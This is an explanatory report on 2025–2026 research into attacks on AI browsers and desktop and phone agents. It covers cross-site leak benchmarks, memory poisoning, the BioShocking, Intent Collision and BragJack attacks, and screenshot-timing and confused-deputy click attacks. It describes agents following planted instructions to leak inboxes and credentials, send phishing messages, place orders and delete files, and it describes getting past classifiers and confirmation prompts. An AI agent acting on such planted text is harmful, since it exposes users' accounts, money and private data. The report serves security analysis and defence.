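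Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a more harmful case. A user visits a phishing site that imitates a bank and lists a false telephone number. The agent might recognise the fraud at the time but later recall the number without its source, and give it when the user asks for the bank's number. The researchers did not carry out this attack, but they saw Atlas confuse which facts had come from which tab, the kind of mistake the attack depends on.

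*From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, a 2026 survey, explains that a single false entry can influence many later tasks when an agent reuses its memory across sessions. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tested this with a computer-use agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four scenarios, content from one session entered the agent's long-term memory and later affected unrelated tasks. Each scenario had two versions, one where the user started the later task and one where it ran on a schedule. Each version was tested 15 times, and attack success rates ranged from 53% to 100% across scenarios and versions. In the two scenarios with hidden side effects, the agent still completed the user's task whenever the attack succeeded, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. These rates do not carry over to AI browsers, which store and retrieve memories differently.

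### The companies' responses

Roesner and Kohlbrenner notified all seven companies more than 60 days before publication. According to their paper, Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and replied thoughtfully. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied. Later accounts differ on Firefox and Perplexity. The project's website lists Firefox both as having declined the report and as not having replied, and according to the University of Washington article, Perplexity declined it.

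OpenAI was right that the simplified injection did not show how well Atlas would resist a realistic one. But researchers keep finding new injections that work, whereas access to other sites' data is a design choice that a company can change without waiting for a better model.

The paper recommends that users avoid AI browsers for now. The website advises caution more generally, warns particularly against Claude for Chrome, and describes Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but safer. Microsoft, which makes Edge, supported the research with gifts.

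OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas, the browser in the one complete demonstration, was scheduled to stop working on August 9, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that the ChatGPT desktop app gained a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and a separate cloud browser in which agents work remotely. 9to5Mac notes that OpenAI recommends its Chrome extension for tasks that need a signed-in session or open tabs. These successors still combine an agent with the user's accounts, but the Washington tests did not measure how well they keep sites apart.

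### Four trust zones

The security company Trail of Bits reached a similar diagnosis in January 2026, after attacking several AI browsers. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides an AI browser's surroundings into four trust zones. The chat context is the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers run the language model. Browsing origins are the websites that the user visits, each with its own private data. The external network is everything else, including attackers' pages and files. Four classes of violation occur when data crosses between these zones without adequate control:

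- Injection brings untrusted content into the chat, for example when the agent reads an attacker's page or a PDF.
- Context in (CTX_IN) brings a user's private data from a website into the chat.
- Reverse context in (REV_CTX_IN) uses data from the chat to change something on the browsing side, such as which account the user is logged in to.
- Context out (CTX_OUT) sends data from the chat to the outside, for example in the address of a page that the agent opens.

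Injection alone made an agent claim that the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had walked on the Moon. Injection combined with reverse context in let the testers silently log a user in to an account the testers controlled. A user who did not notice might then type private information into that account. The most serious attacks combined injection, context in and context out. In one, an agent read the planted instructions, fetched private data from a service where the user was logged in, and leaked it. In another, the agent used personalised search results to work out the user's location.

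Trail of Bits compares these attacks to two old problems in web security. In cross-site scripting, an attacker runs a malicious script as part of a trusted site. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in, and the site accepts it as the user's own. Agents bring back request forgery because their requests automatically include the user's login cookies.

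The classes show which step of an attack a defence can block. An agent that runs in a separate browser without the user's cookies can still read a malicious page, but it has much less private data to leak. However, it cannot work in the user's accounts unless the user logs in again in that browser.

The evidence behind the model is harder to judge. Trail of Bits successfully attacked several real AI browsers but did not name them, because the companies declined to coordinate the disclosure. Its post also gives no success rates and does not show whether the companies have since fixed the flaws.

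### Measuring leaks between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) supplied the missing rates. Its benchmark, SOPBench, pairs a source page containing private data with a sink page to which the data could leak. The ten kinds of source include banks, email and pharmacies, and the five kinds of sink are modelled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Nearly all the pages are imitations with invented data.

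In the main test, the user asks the agent to do something with private data on the source page. The user then moves to the sink page and asks for something harmless, such as a reply to a comment. An attacker has planted instructions on that page to make the agent enter the private data. This can work even when the two pages are separate, because the agent still has the data in its history. The researchers counted a violation only when the text the agent entered exactly matched the data the attacker wanted, so partial leaks did not count.

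The researchers ran the open-source agents 100 times on each of the 50 combinations, but ran Atlas and Comet only three times on each because they had to operate them by hand. The published counts add up to leaks in 99 of 150 runs (66%) for Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, and 92 of 150 (61%) for Comet, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three runs are too few to judge any single combination, but the totals show that leaks were not rare.

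These results fill part of the gap in the Washington study. Comet had refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple instructions, but it often followed the ones that Wang and colleagues tailored to each page. One test used an embedded page and the other used the agent's history, so together they do not measure a change in Comet over time.

The leak rate also depended heavily on the kind of page. With GPT-5.4, the open-source AI browser BrowserOS leaked data in an average of 98% of runs on the imitation Google Forms, but in only 20% on the imitation Reddit pages. One likely reason is that a form normally asks for information, so a request for private data looks less out of place there. An attacker can also own an entire form but usually controls only one post or comment on Reddit. After another model repeatedly revised the planted instructions, the average on the Reddit pages rose to about 54%.

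Without an attacker planting instructions, whether BrowserOS carried data from one page to another depended entirely on the task. It never did so when it visited two separate pages. In a second test, the sink page displayed the source page in an embedded frame, and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page in a text box on the sink page. BrowserOS copied the private data every time.

The 100% rate overstates the practical risk, because the request almost required the agent to copy the embedded text and real sites that hold private data often block other sites from displaying them in frames. The test does show that an agent can break the separation between websites while doing exactly what its user asked, and that a filter for malicious instructions would detect nothing on the page.

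None of the three projects documents theft from an actual user. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used their own accounts and test sites, and Wang and colleagues avoided sending data to live services. In every SOPBench test, the agent encounters the attacker's text just after handling private data. A real attacker would have to wait for that sequence or cause it, and get past any safeguards that the website or the browser's maker had added. The 66% for Atlas is therefore the attack's success rate once that sequence had been set up, not an estimate of how often users lose data.

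### SOPGuard and useful transfers

Keeping sites apart makes an agent less useful, because its value comes largely from moving data between them. Someone may want an agent to copy an order number from a shop into a message to a friend, or a flight from an airline's page into a calendar. Roesner and Kohlbrenner acknowledge the problem. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser in their tests and also the most limited.

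Trail of Bits proposes an extended same-origin policy that would make this conflict severe. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the chat. The agent could send requests freely if the list was empty, and only to the listed origin if there was just one. If there were two or more, it could send no requests at all, because nobody could tell which site had influenced it. The agent could not, for example, compare fares on two airlines' websites and then book a flight.

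Wang and colleagues leave the decision about each transfer to the user. Their system, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads from a web page with its origin. Anything the agent produces from that material, such as a summary or an average of several numbers, inherits the labels of the pages it came from. Before the agent types text into a page, the system compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, a pop-up shows the two origins, and the user approves or denies the action. A transfer the user approves no longer counts as a violation, just as copying and pasting by hand does not.

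The difficult step is working out which pages a new piece of text came from. SOPGuard asks the agent's own model which sources it used, because giving the text the labels of every page in the history would be safe but would cause constant false alarms. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the answers closely matched human judgements, with an average overlap of at least 0.955 out of 1 when the agent had read pages from two to ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate. The final comparison follows a fixed rule, but the labels depend partly on a model that an attacker can try to mislead. Attempts to do so in 100 test cases raised the violation rate only slightly.

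The researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, and violations in SOPBench fell to zero. They found no statistically detectable loss of task success on three general benchmarks or on a set of harmless tasks across several sites. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the extra calls to the model cost money.

These tests do not show how many pop-ups a person would see in a day's work. Many companies spread one service over several web addresses, and under the strict definition of an origin, each move between them could trigger a pop-up. The zero result also depends on counting an attack as prevented once it reaches the user, who may approve it anyway, as people in Yan's experiment often did with excessive actions. *SPIDES* (2026), another system for browser agents, also uses information-flow control.

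Labels based on origin also miss some leaks. Trail of Bits stole data from an Instagram account by sending its owner a direct message, which the agent read when the owner asked for a summary. The attacker's message and the private messages were on the same site, so comparing origins would not have stopped the agent from replying with private data in the Instagram chat. SOPGuard labels only what the agent reads from web pages. If a user includes a driver's licence number in the request itself, the number has no origin label, and SOPGuard would not intervene if the agent typed it into a phishing form.

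## Attacks on commercial AI browsers published in 2026

Between June and September 2026, security researchers published three attacks on commercial AI browsers. In June, the browser-security company LayerX described BioShocking, in which a web page drew agents into a game and got them to hand over login details. In August, the AI-agent security company Zenity presented Intent Collision, in which instructions planted in emails, calendar invitations or social media comments diverted an agent from an ordinary task. In September, the security researcher Gal Weizman published BragJack, in which a malicious browser extension took over a browser's AI features.

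| | BioShocking | Intent Collision | BragJack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | A web page with a puzzle | An email, calendar invitation or social media comment | A malicious extension already in the browser |
| What the user does | Asks the agent to win the game | Asks for a routine task, such as a summary of new emails | Installs the extension |
| What the attacker could reach | Login details in a code repository | Emails, files, contacts and accounts, and on some products the computer itself | Files and the camera |
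| Products | ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Chrome with Gemini, Edge with Copilot | Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon, Claude in Chrome |
| Companies' response | Only OpenAI had fixed it by publication | Some companies issued fixes, others called the behaviour intended | Patches and bounties |

Comet and Claude in Chrome were vulnerable to all three attacks.

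### BioShocking

LayerX built a web page with a puzzle inspired by the video game *BioShock*, whose brainwashed main character obeys a trigger phrase. The user opened the page and asked the agent to win the puzzle, which rewarded wrong answers such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent had learned that wrong answers earned points, the puzzle sent it to the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. There the agent copied login details from a harmless file that LayerX had prepared for the test and passed them to the attacker. All six agents tested did this.

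People have long used fiction to jailbreak chatbots, which means getting them to produce text that their makers wanted them to withhold. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the same trick gives an attacker access to the user's accounts when the model is an agent working inside them.

LayerX thinks the game worked because a model's safety training is based on the assumption that its surroundings are real, so an agent that accepts the page's fiction treats a theft as another move in the game. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, the company believes prompt injection or false entries in an agent's memory could have the same effect.

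The demonstration does not establish that explanation. LayerX does not report what the agents did when a page asked for the same file without a game, so the game's contribution is unknown. Comet often leaked private data in Wang and colleagues' tests without any such game. LayerX also does not say how many times it tried the attack, so "six out of six" shows that the attack can work on each product but not how reliably.

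BioShocking is hard to prevent by teaching an agent to ignore instructions on web pages, because the user had asked the agent to win a puzzle and winning meant following the puzzle's rules. It was suspicious, however, that the puzzle required a file from the user's employer. A rule about where data may go could catch this without assessing the puzzle itself. SOPGuard, for example, asks the user before an agent types data from one website into another, though nobody has reported testing it against BioShocking.

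LayerX similarly recommends that AI browsers ask before reading from a logged-in account and let users set firm limits on what an agent can reach during a task. A request to access GitHub in the middle of a game would be easier to answer sensibly than most permission requests, because the game has so little to do with GitHub. LayerX also wants agents to notice text on a page claiming that the normal rules no longer apply, but this check would again rely on the model's judgement, which failed in the puzzle attack.

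LayerX reported the attack to Perplexity on October 20, 2025, to OpenAI, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma on October 30, and to Anthropic on January 26, 2026. When LayerX published its findings in June, only OpenAI had fixed the problem. Anthropic had tried to, but LayerX says the patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. On June 30, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) still reported that most of the companies had not fixed the problem.

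LayerX is the only source for this account. It gives the date of each report but not of OpenAI's fix, and it does not explain what OpenAI changed, so it is unclear whether the fix blocks only this puzzle or adds safeguards to Atlas's use of logged-in accounts in general.

### Intent Collision

Zenity presented its attacks on August 5 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. It named them PleaseFix, after ClickFix, a scam in which a web page persuades a person to run a harmful command by presenting it as a fix. In PleaseFix, the attacker deceives the agent instead of a person.

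These attacks use a technique called Intent Collision. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* explains that the attacker exploits the weak separation between the user's request and the page's text by connecting the two. The agent then merges them into one plan and pursues the attacker's goal as though it were part of the user's request. For example, a user might ask the agent to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X, and a comment under the post then directs the agent to carry out the attacker's task as part of signing up.

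This is a form of indirect prompt injection, as SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes it. The new name usefully highlights that the planted text does not have to tell the agent to abandon its task. The attack is a direct challenge to action checks such as Anthropic's classifier for Claude in Chrome, because the harmful action looks like a step the user wanted.

Zenity calls the attacks "zero-click", meaning that the victim never has to click on a malicious link. The victim still has to ask the agent for something that leads it to the planted text. This can easily happen when the text is in an inbox and the victim asks for a summary of recent emails.

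The consequences depended on what each product allowed its agent to do:

- On Claude in Chrome, a malicious email led the agent to leak the contents of a Gmail inbox and share the user's Google Drive files with the attacker. Because the agent could read verification codes in the inbox, Zenity could also take over accounts on Slack and X.
- On Comet, a calendar invitation gave the attacker access to files on the computer and to the user's password manager, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*.
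- On Atlas, a comment on X led the agent to send phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. A similar comment led to an Amazon order for delivery to the attacker's address.
- On Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Edge with Copilot, the agent could reach developer tools and internal services running on the user's own machine. CTech reports that this could potentially have given the attacker control of the machine.

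Atlas is the most informative case because Zenity Labs considered it the best protected of the browsers it had tested. OpenAI had given the agent no access to the user's files or to services on their computer. Atlas also blocked some pages, used classifiers to detect malicious content and asked for confirmation before sensitive actions. Zenity got past the classifiers and the confirmation, which relied on judging whether something looked wrong. It could not make Atlas press Amazon's final purchase button, because the browser's code prevented this regardless of what the agent had read.

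The order still went through because Atlas asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place it, and Rufus treated the request as the customer's. The limit worked as written, but it applied only to a button, so it didn't prevent the purchase. To protect the user's money, it would have had to cover every way of placing an order, including through another company's tools. Amazon could also have asked the customer to confirm the new delivery address outside the browser session.

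In the abstract of its conference talk, on its *Black Hat USA* page, Zenity promises to show why limits enforced in code beat model training "every time". The Atlas test supports a narrower conclusion. The coded limit was the only one Zenity could not break, and it still did not prevent the purchase.

Zenity does not report how often any of these attacks succeeded. Its researchers spent days on a single obstacle, as a determined criminal could, so the demonstrations show what a patient attacker can achieve but provide little evidence about the risk in ordinary use.

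### Why some companies did not patch

Zenity told all five companies about the attacks before publishing. According to CTech, some issued fixes, while others argued that their products were working as intended. Zenity (2026) disclosed attacks on Comet in March, involving local files and the password manager 1Password, and TechIntelPro reports that Perplexity had dealt with the problem in the browser before that disclosure. The Comet attack that CTech described in August appears to be one of these, so at least one of the five reported hijacks probably no longer worked by then.

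SecurityWeek reported that the flaws behind the attacks on Atlas and Claude in Chrome were still unpatched in August. Anthropic had received reports about Claude in Chrome in December 2025 and January 2026 and classed them as "informative", a label companies generally use for bug reports that are useful but do not call for a fix. OpenAI received Zenity's findings on January 11. On February 17 it acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and told Zenity it was working to make agents more resistant.

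A conventional patch corrects a mistake, such as a missing password check, without taking anything away from legitimate users. In Zenity's attacks, the agent read a page and then acted in the user's accounts, which is what people buy an AI browser to do. Zenity accepts that OpenAI had no single faulty line of code to correct. In *PleaseFix*, Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, goes further and calls the browsers' wide powers "design choices, not vulnerabilities" (Bargury, 2026). He agrees with the companies that told him their products worked as intended, but disagrees with them about whether the design is acceptable.

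In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The post also acknowledged that agent mode gives attackers more to target. Schneier (2025) argues in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* that nobody can block prompt injections as a class without new basic science.

Companies can still limit what a hijacked agent can reach, and Bargury's list shows how much the products differ. Comet gave the agent access to the user's files, Gemini and Edge let it reach services on the user's computer, and Claude could run scripts on any website. Atlas was usable without access to the user's files or local services. A company could also make users turn on such powers for one task at a time. A company that calls a power "intended functionality" is therefore arguing that it is worth the risk, which users can't easily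 judge when the company hasn't told them how often attacks succeed.

All five browsers can act in a user's logged-in accounts after reading a stranger's text. Removing this ability is a harder choice, because an agent without it could not answer a stranger's email.

It soon mattered little whether Atlas itself was patched, because OpenAI had scheduled the browser to stop working four days after Zenity's talk.

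### BragJack and the extension next door

BragJack starts with a malicious extension in the user's browser rather than with a web page. Extensions are small add-on programs, such as ad blockers and spelling checkers, that run inside the browser with permissions the user grants when installing them. Ofonagoro lists the AI agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon as targets, along with Claude in Chrome. *How one extension hijacked 5 browsers' built-in AI* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that an attacker with a single extension could use the AI features to read files and spy through the camera.

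An ordinary browser extension cannot open a computer's files or switch on its camera unnoticed. A built-in AI assistant may be able to do both, because a user might ask it about a document or talk to it on video. The browser therefore has to isolate the assistant from extensions, just as it isolates one website's pages from another's scripts. When that isolation fails, the extension gains the assistant's powers.

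A failure of isolation lets an attacker's program interfere with the assistant itself, or send it commands through a route that the browser treats as trusted, whereas a prompt injection only supplies text that the model may or may not follow. The assistant would therefore remain exposed even if its model ignored every instruction on every web page. However, the company can fix the flaw in the browser's code without making the assistant less useful, because users don't need a spelling checker, for example, to be able to operate the camera.

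Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an extension with only basic permissions could take over the Gemini panel in Chrome. The extension could then use the camera and microphone, take screenshots of any website and open local files. Google released a fix in early January 2026, before Unit 42 published the details.

CyberScoop reported that LayerX had found a flaw in Anthropic's Chrome extension that combined the two kinds of attack. Any other extension, even one without special permissions, could plant hidden instructions for Claude. The instructions were a prompt injection, but they reached the agent only because nothing blocked the other extension.

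Companies have an established routine for handling flaws of this kind. Weizman's work led to patches, bounties (payments for reporting a flaw) and two CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Security staff can use a CVE to check whether the browsers they manage still contain a particular flaw, but they have no comparable reference when a vendor files a report as "informative".

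Many browser extensions can read every page their user visits, so a criminal who controls one can already steal a great deal without any AI. This makes the added danger from AI browsers less clear, though less so in Unit 42's finding, where an extension needed only basic permissions to reach the camera and files. BragJack also threatens fewer people than an attack that arrives by email, since each victim must first install an extension.

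### The firms behind the findings

LayerX, Zenity and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against the attacks they publish. Zenity announced $125 million in funding in the week of its Black Hat talk and plans to spend part of it on the research group that found the attacks. Unit 42's account of the Gemini flaw recommends Palo Alto Networks' own Prisma Browser. LayerX's *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (2026) appears on a website that promotes the company's security platform and announces its acquisition by Akamai, a large internet infrastructure company.

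The findings have some independent support despite this commercial interest. Google fixed the flaw that Unit 42 reported, and OpenAI fixed BioShocking and acknowledged Zenity's report, which companies rarely do for attacks that don't work. University researchers in Washington also found that agents can carry data across the boundary between websites. The commercial interest is more likely to affect what the firms leave out, such as failed attempts, which don't attract customers the way a memorable name and a video of one success do.

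Vendors have sometimes disputed such claims. The security company SquareX reported that a hidden interface in Comet could run commands on users' computers. Perplexity called the report "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*. Perplexity, like SquareX, has a commercial interest, and outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute when neither side publishes a test that others can repeat.

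### Demonstrations and real victims

The credentials stolen in BioShocking were part of LayerX's own test, and Zenity's account hijackings were demonstrations. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* found no confirmed abuse of BioShocking by criminals, and its *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that the research on Zenity's attacks did not confirm widespread exploitation. PointGuard AI is another security vendor, so it has no obvious reason to play down the threat.

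Earlier attacks on Atlas followed the same pattern. Soon after Atlas launched in October 2025, a user showed on social media that a web page could make the agent replace the clipboard's contents with a malicious link, which a victim might later paste into the browser (Fortune, 2025). Fortune did not report an actual theft.

Real attacks could go unnoticed for some time. A hijacked agent works in the user's own logged-in browser, so a bank or email provider would see what looks like normal activity from a familiar device. The victim might blame a stolen password. The lack of known cases is therefore only moderate evidence that criminals are not using these methods.

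Public counts of AI incidents can also mislead. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI harms and summarises it automatically. The entry titled *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) describes Zenity's findings as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property", although it concerns a conference demonstration. Another entry, *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), attributes BioShocking jointly to LayerX and the University of Washington, although the university's study was separate. Counting these entries as breaches would be wrong because neither involved theft from real people. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views.

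Malicious extensions, in contrast, have harmed real users. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) describes extensions that imitated a legitimate AI tool from the company AITOPIA and copied people's conversations with chatbots. The thieves got their software into many people's browsers, which is the one thing an attacker needs before using BragJack, though they did not hijack an agent. Two Grip Security researchers quoted in the article warn that companies' usual monitoring of computers and networks cannot detect what an extension does inside the browser.

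## Agents that operate desktops and phones

Zenity's attack on Comet reached files on the user's computer because Perplexity had given the browser's agent access to them. An agent that controls a whole desktop or phone has such access from the start. It can open documents, change settings, send messages, switch between applications and run commands in a terminal (a window for typing instructions to the operating system).

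Text on a website can therefore lead to damage outside the browser. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this with copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, which the agent visited from a virtual machine (a simulated computer that testers can reset). The attacker could write only where ordinary users can, such as in a forum comment, whereas the experiment with invisible form fields, also led by Liao, assumed that the attacker could alter a website's code. In a typical case, the user asked the agent to find out how to install a program and then install it. The planted text presented a harmful action, such as deleting local files, as a necessary step.

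The researchers ran each of 864 test cases three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. Attacks succeeded in 7.6% of cases with OpenAI's Operator and 42.9% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025. Some attacks failed because the agent wasn't capable enough to carry them out. When the attacker wanted local files sent to the forum or the file-sharing site, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in about half the cases but never succeeded. More capable models can complete the attacks they attempt. In a later test of 50 cases chosen for their high attack success rates, attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.6 in 25.

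### What a click activates

Some AI agents act by calling named functions, such as one for sending email, and a developer can block individual functions with a rule. A GUI agent's click, however, specifies only a position on the screen. As Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Confused Deputy*, a rule based only on the coordinates cannot distinguish a click that opens a menu from one that resets a password.

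In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a Microsoft team (Jones, Severi and colleagues, July 2025) describes seven classes of risk: deceptive interfaces, running an attacker's code, exposure of the agent's reasoning, bypassed confirmations, indirect prompt injection, confusion over whether the user or the agent acted, and harmful content, which includes misuse of private data. The team illustrates the risks with three case studies on Operator, whose developers have since added protections.

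In the first, the user asked Operator to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The page's only visible button lay over a hidden form belonging to another site, and clicking it triggered a simulated payment. This attack, known as clickjacking, would probably have fooled a person too. It also bypassed a safeguard specific to agents, because Operator normally asked for confirmation before sensitive actions but had no reason to ask before opening a blog.

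In the second case, a post on a technical forum led Operator through a series of ordinary-looking steps that ended with the attacker's code running. Operator did not stop to ask for confirmation at any step. The code ran inside the isolated environment that OpenAI provides for the agent, so the attack did not reach a user's computer.

The third case is less convincing. An agent built on Operator's model wrote its private reasoning into a file that the user could read, apparently because the file's name suggested that only administrators had access. But the researchers had changed the agent's software to send the reasoning there.

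In a smaller test with no attacker, a text file on the computer contained a user's name and phone number. When the researchers told the agent to fill in a form as soon as possible, it copied the details from the file. It sometimes submitted the form even though it had said it would ask first.

Jones and colleagues trace these failures to three weaknesses in how developers build agents:

- Agents do not keep track of where their input came from, so a stranger's forum post can influence a plan as much as the user's request.
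- Nothing ties an action firmly to an interface element. The agent does not check that a button does what its label promises, or that the button is still there when the click lands.
- Users delegate too much at once. The agent works with all the permissions of the user's session instead of a narrower set for the task, and a website cannot tell the agent's clicks from the user's.

Jones and colleagues recommend fixed checks before purchases and file changes, permissions that expire, a fresh environment for each task, and a verifiable mark on every action showing that an agent performed it. They did not test these measures or report success rates for their attacks. They found similar weaknesses in other agents but keep the details of those systems confidential.

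### The visual confused deputy

In 1988, the computer scientist Norm Hardy described the "confused deputy", a program that misuses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to agents that work from screenshots. A visual confused deputy chooses a point on the screen where it perceives one element, but the real display has a different element there. The agent then takes an unintended action with the user's permissions.

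An agent can click or tap the wrong thing for three reasons. The model can misjudge where a button is, which requires no attacker. Malicious software can alter the screenshot before the model receives it. Or the screen can change after the agent takes the screenshot but before it acts.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated the second with an imitation of a security team's dashboard. They altered the screenshot so that a routine button and an administrator's button for resetting credentials appeared to have swapped places. Clicking where the routine button appeared opened the reset dialog. The demonstration used no language model; the researchers themselves clicked where they expected one to click.

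The attack assumes that the attacker controls the harness, the program that takes the screenshots and performs the clicks. Such an attacker could press the administrator's button without deceiving the model, but altering the screenshot helps conceal the attack. The agent's log would show a sensible decision about a plausible screen, and an investigator might attribute the reset to a misclick.

Liu and colleagues also overstate how common misclicks are. They cite *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) for the share of actions that miss their target, but that benchmark measured the share of tasks agents completed, which was 43.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A task can fail for many reasons other than a misplaced click. Liu and colleagues' separate figures on how accurately models locate buttons come from older models.

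### A second look at each click

Liu and colleagues propose a guardrail that runs outside the agent. Before each click, it compares the part of the screen around the click with stored pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. It also compares the agent's stated reason for the click with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous intentions. In the basic version, the guardrail blocks the click if either comparison indicates danger.

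The two comparisons catch different mistakes. In 20 scenarios with neutral buttons such as "Send", the stated reasons revealed all of the dangerous clicks and the pictures revealed none, because the button looks the same whether it sends stolen passwords or a weekly report. But when an agent misjudges a button's position, its stated reason is usually harmless, and only the picture can reveal the error.

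The researchers then simulated 1,040 clicks on 260 screenshots from professional software, with three wrong clicks for every correct one. The best combination blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks but also 11.2% of the correct ones, which is too many false alarms for everyday use. If the errors were independent, the guardrail would interrupt about 70% of ten-click tasks in which every click was correct.

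In another test, based on 13 scenarios from an existing safety benchmark, the guardrail blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six safe ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the seven was a mismatch between what the agent intended and what it clicked. The guardrail stopped the other six because the buttons themselves looked dangerous.

The guardrail also does not examine typed text, so it misses harmful terminal commands and emails. Because it checks each click separately, it misses harm that builds up over several steps. Someone has to collect suitable examples for each workplace. The guardrail would need its own picture of the display to protect against a tampered screenshot, and an attacker who controlled the harness could supply an innocent-sounding reason along with the click.

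### Seconds between the screenshot and the click

The third cause, a screen that changes too late for the agent to notice, is a version of an old security flaw known as "time of check to time of use". A program checks that something is safe, but it changes before the program uses it. GUI agents leave an unusually long gap between the check and the use because a large model needs several seconds to process a screenshot and choose an action.

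Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between an agent's screenshot and its click, using an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten desktop tasks, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Xu then used this delay to redirect clicks. In one attack, a hidden window appeared over an order button after the agent had taken its screenshot and received the click in all 45 attempts. The same attack worked in 57.8% of attempts with GPT-4o and never with Qwen3.6-plus, because those models aimed at slightly different points. Xu expects that an attacker could adjust for this.

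In another attack, an invisible change to a web page sent the user's order form to the attacker. It succeeded in all attempts with Claude and Qwen and in 91.1% of attempts with GPT-4o. Training a model to resist prompt injection would not help against either attack, because the model reads no planted instructions and chooses the right button for the screen it was shown.

Xu's proposed defence takes a second screenshot immediately before the click and compares it with the first, checking the area around the target and then the rest of the screen. It also looks for suspicious new windows. This takes less than a tenth of a second. With Claude, the defence stopped all 180 attacks that used windows but missed 44 of the 45 invisible page changes. The remaining one raised an alarm because of unrelated movement on the page.

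The check stops the agent if more than 0.2% of the screen outside the target area changes. It raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but Xu tuned it on a quiet desktop. One attack window, about the size of a notification, changed 1.1%, so a harmless notification of that size would presumably stop the agent too.

These desktop attacks require malicious software already running with the user's permissions. Such software can usually read the user's files without an agent, so the attacker gains less than one might expect from the success rates.

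Attackers gain much more on phones. Android isolates apps from one another and makes them ask for permission before they send text messages or use the camera, but a GUI agent has to work across those barriers. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a malicious app with no sensitive permissions. While the agent was deciding where to tap in this app, another app came to the front and received the tap. The malicious app could therefore use the agent to do things that Android would not have allowed it to do itself.

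In tests of 15 attacks on six open-source Android agents, every agent fell for at least ten, and two fell for all 15. The attacks included sending a text message, taking a photo and making a purchase. The average time between an agent's observation and its action ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task.

Confirmation dialogs helped only when they seemed out of place. When a dialog asking to delete files appeared without explanation, the agents refused in 59 of 60 trials. When the malicious app had first claimed that the phone needed to clear temporary files, the agents approved the deletion in 34 of 60. The paper's introduction gives the rise in approvals as 0% to 100%, but only one of the six agents approved every time.

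Qian and colleagues also note that safety measures that make an agent pause to reason give the attacker more time. A slow guard model would have the same drawback unless the harness checked the screen again afterwards.

### Desktop risks from users and from the environment

*RiOSWorld*, a benchmark by Yang, Shao and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, tested agents on a virtual computer connected to the internet. Of its 492 tasks, 254 contained risks from what the agent encountered while working, such as a phishing email. The other 238 contained risks from the user's request, such as an instruction to write malicious code.

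The researchers measured each risk in two ways. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether the agent intended to do the risky thing, and fixed rules checked whether it succeeded. The table gives averages for ten models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Source | Risk | Intended (%) | Completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
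| Environment | Phishing websites | 99.2 | 83.7 |
| Environment | Phishing emails | 95.8 | 41.0 |
| Environment | Pop-ups and advertisements | 90.3 | 57.2 |
| Environment | Misleading text on the screen | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Environment | Fake account logins | 84.9 | 20.5 |
| Environment | Tests meant to keep bots out | 74.6 | 37.5 |
| User | Exposing private data | 97.8 | 58.8 |
| User | Malicious code | 93.8 | 87.1 |
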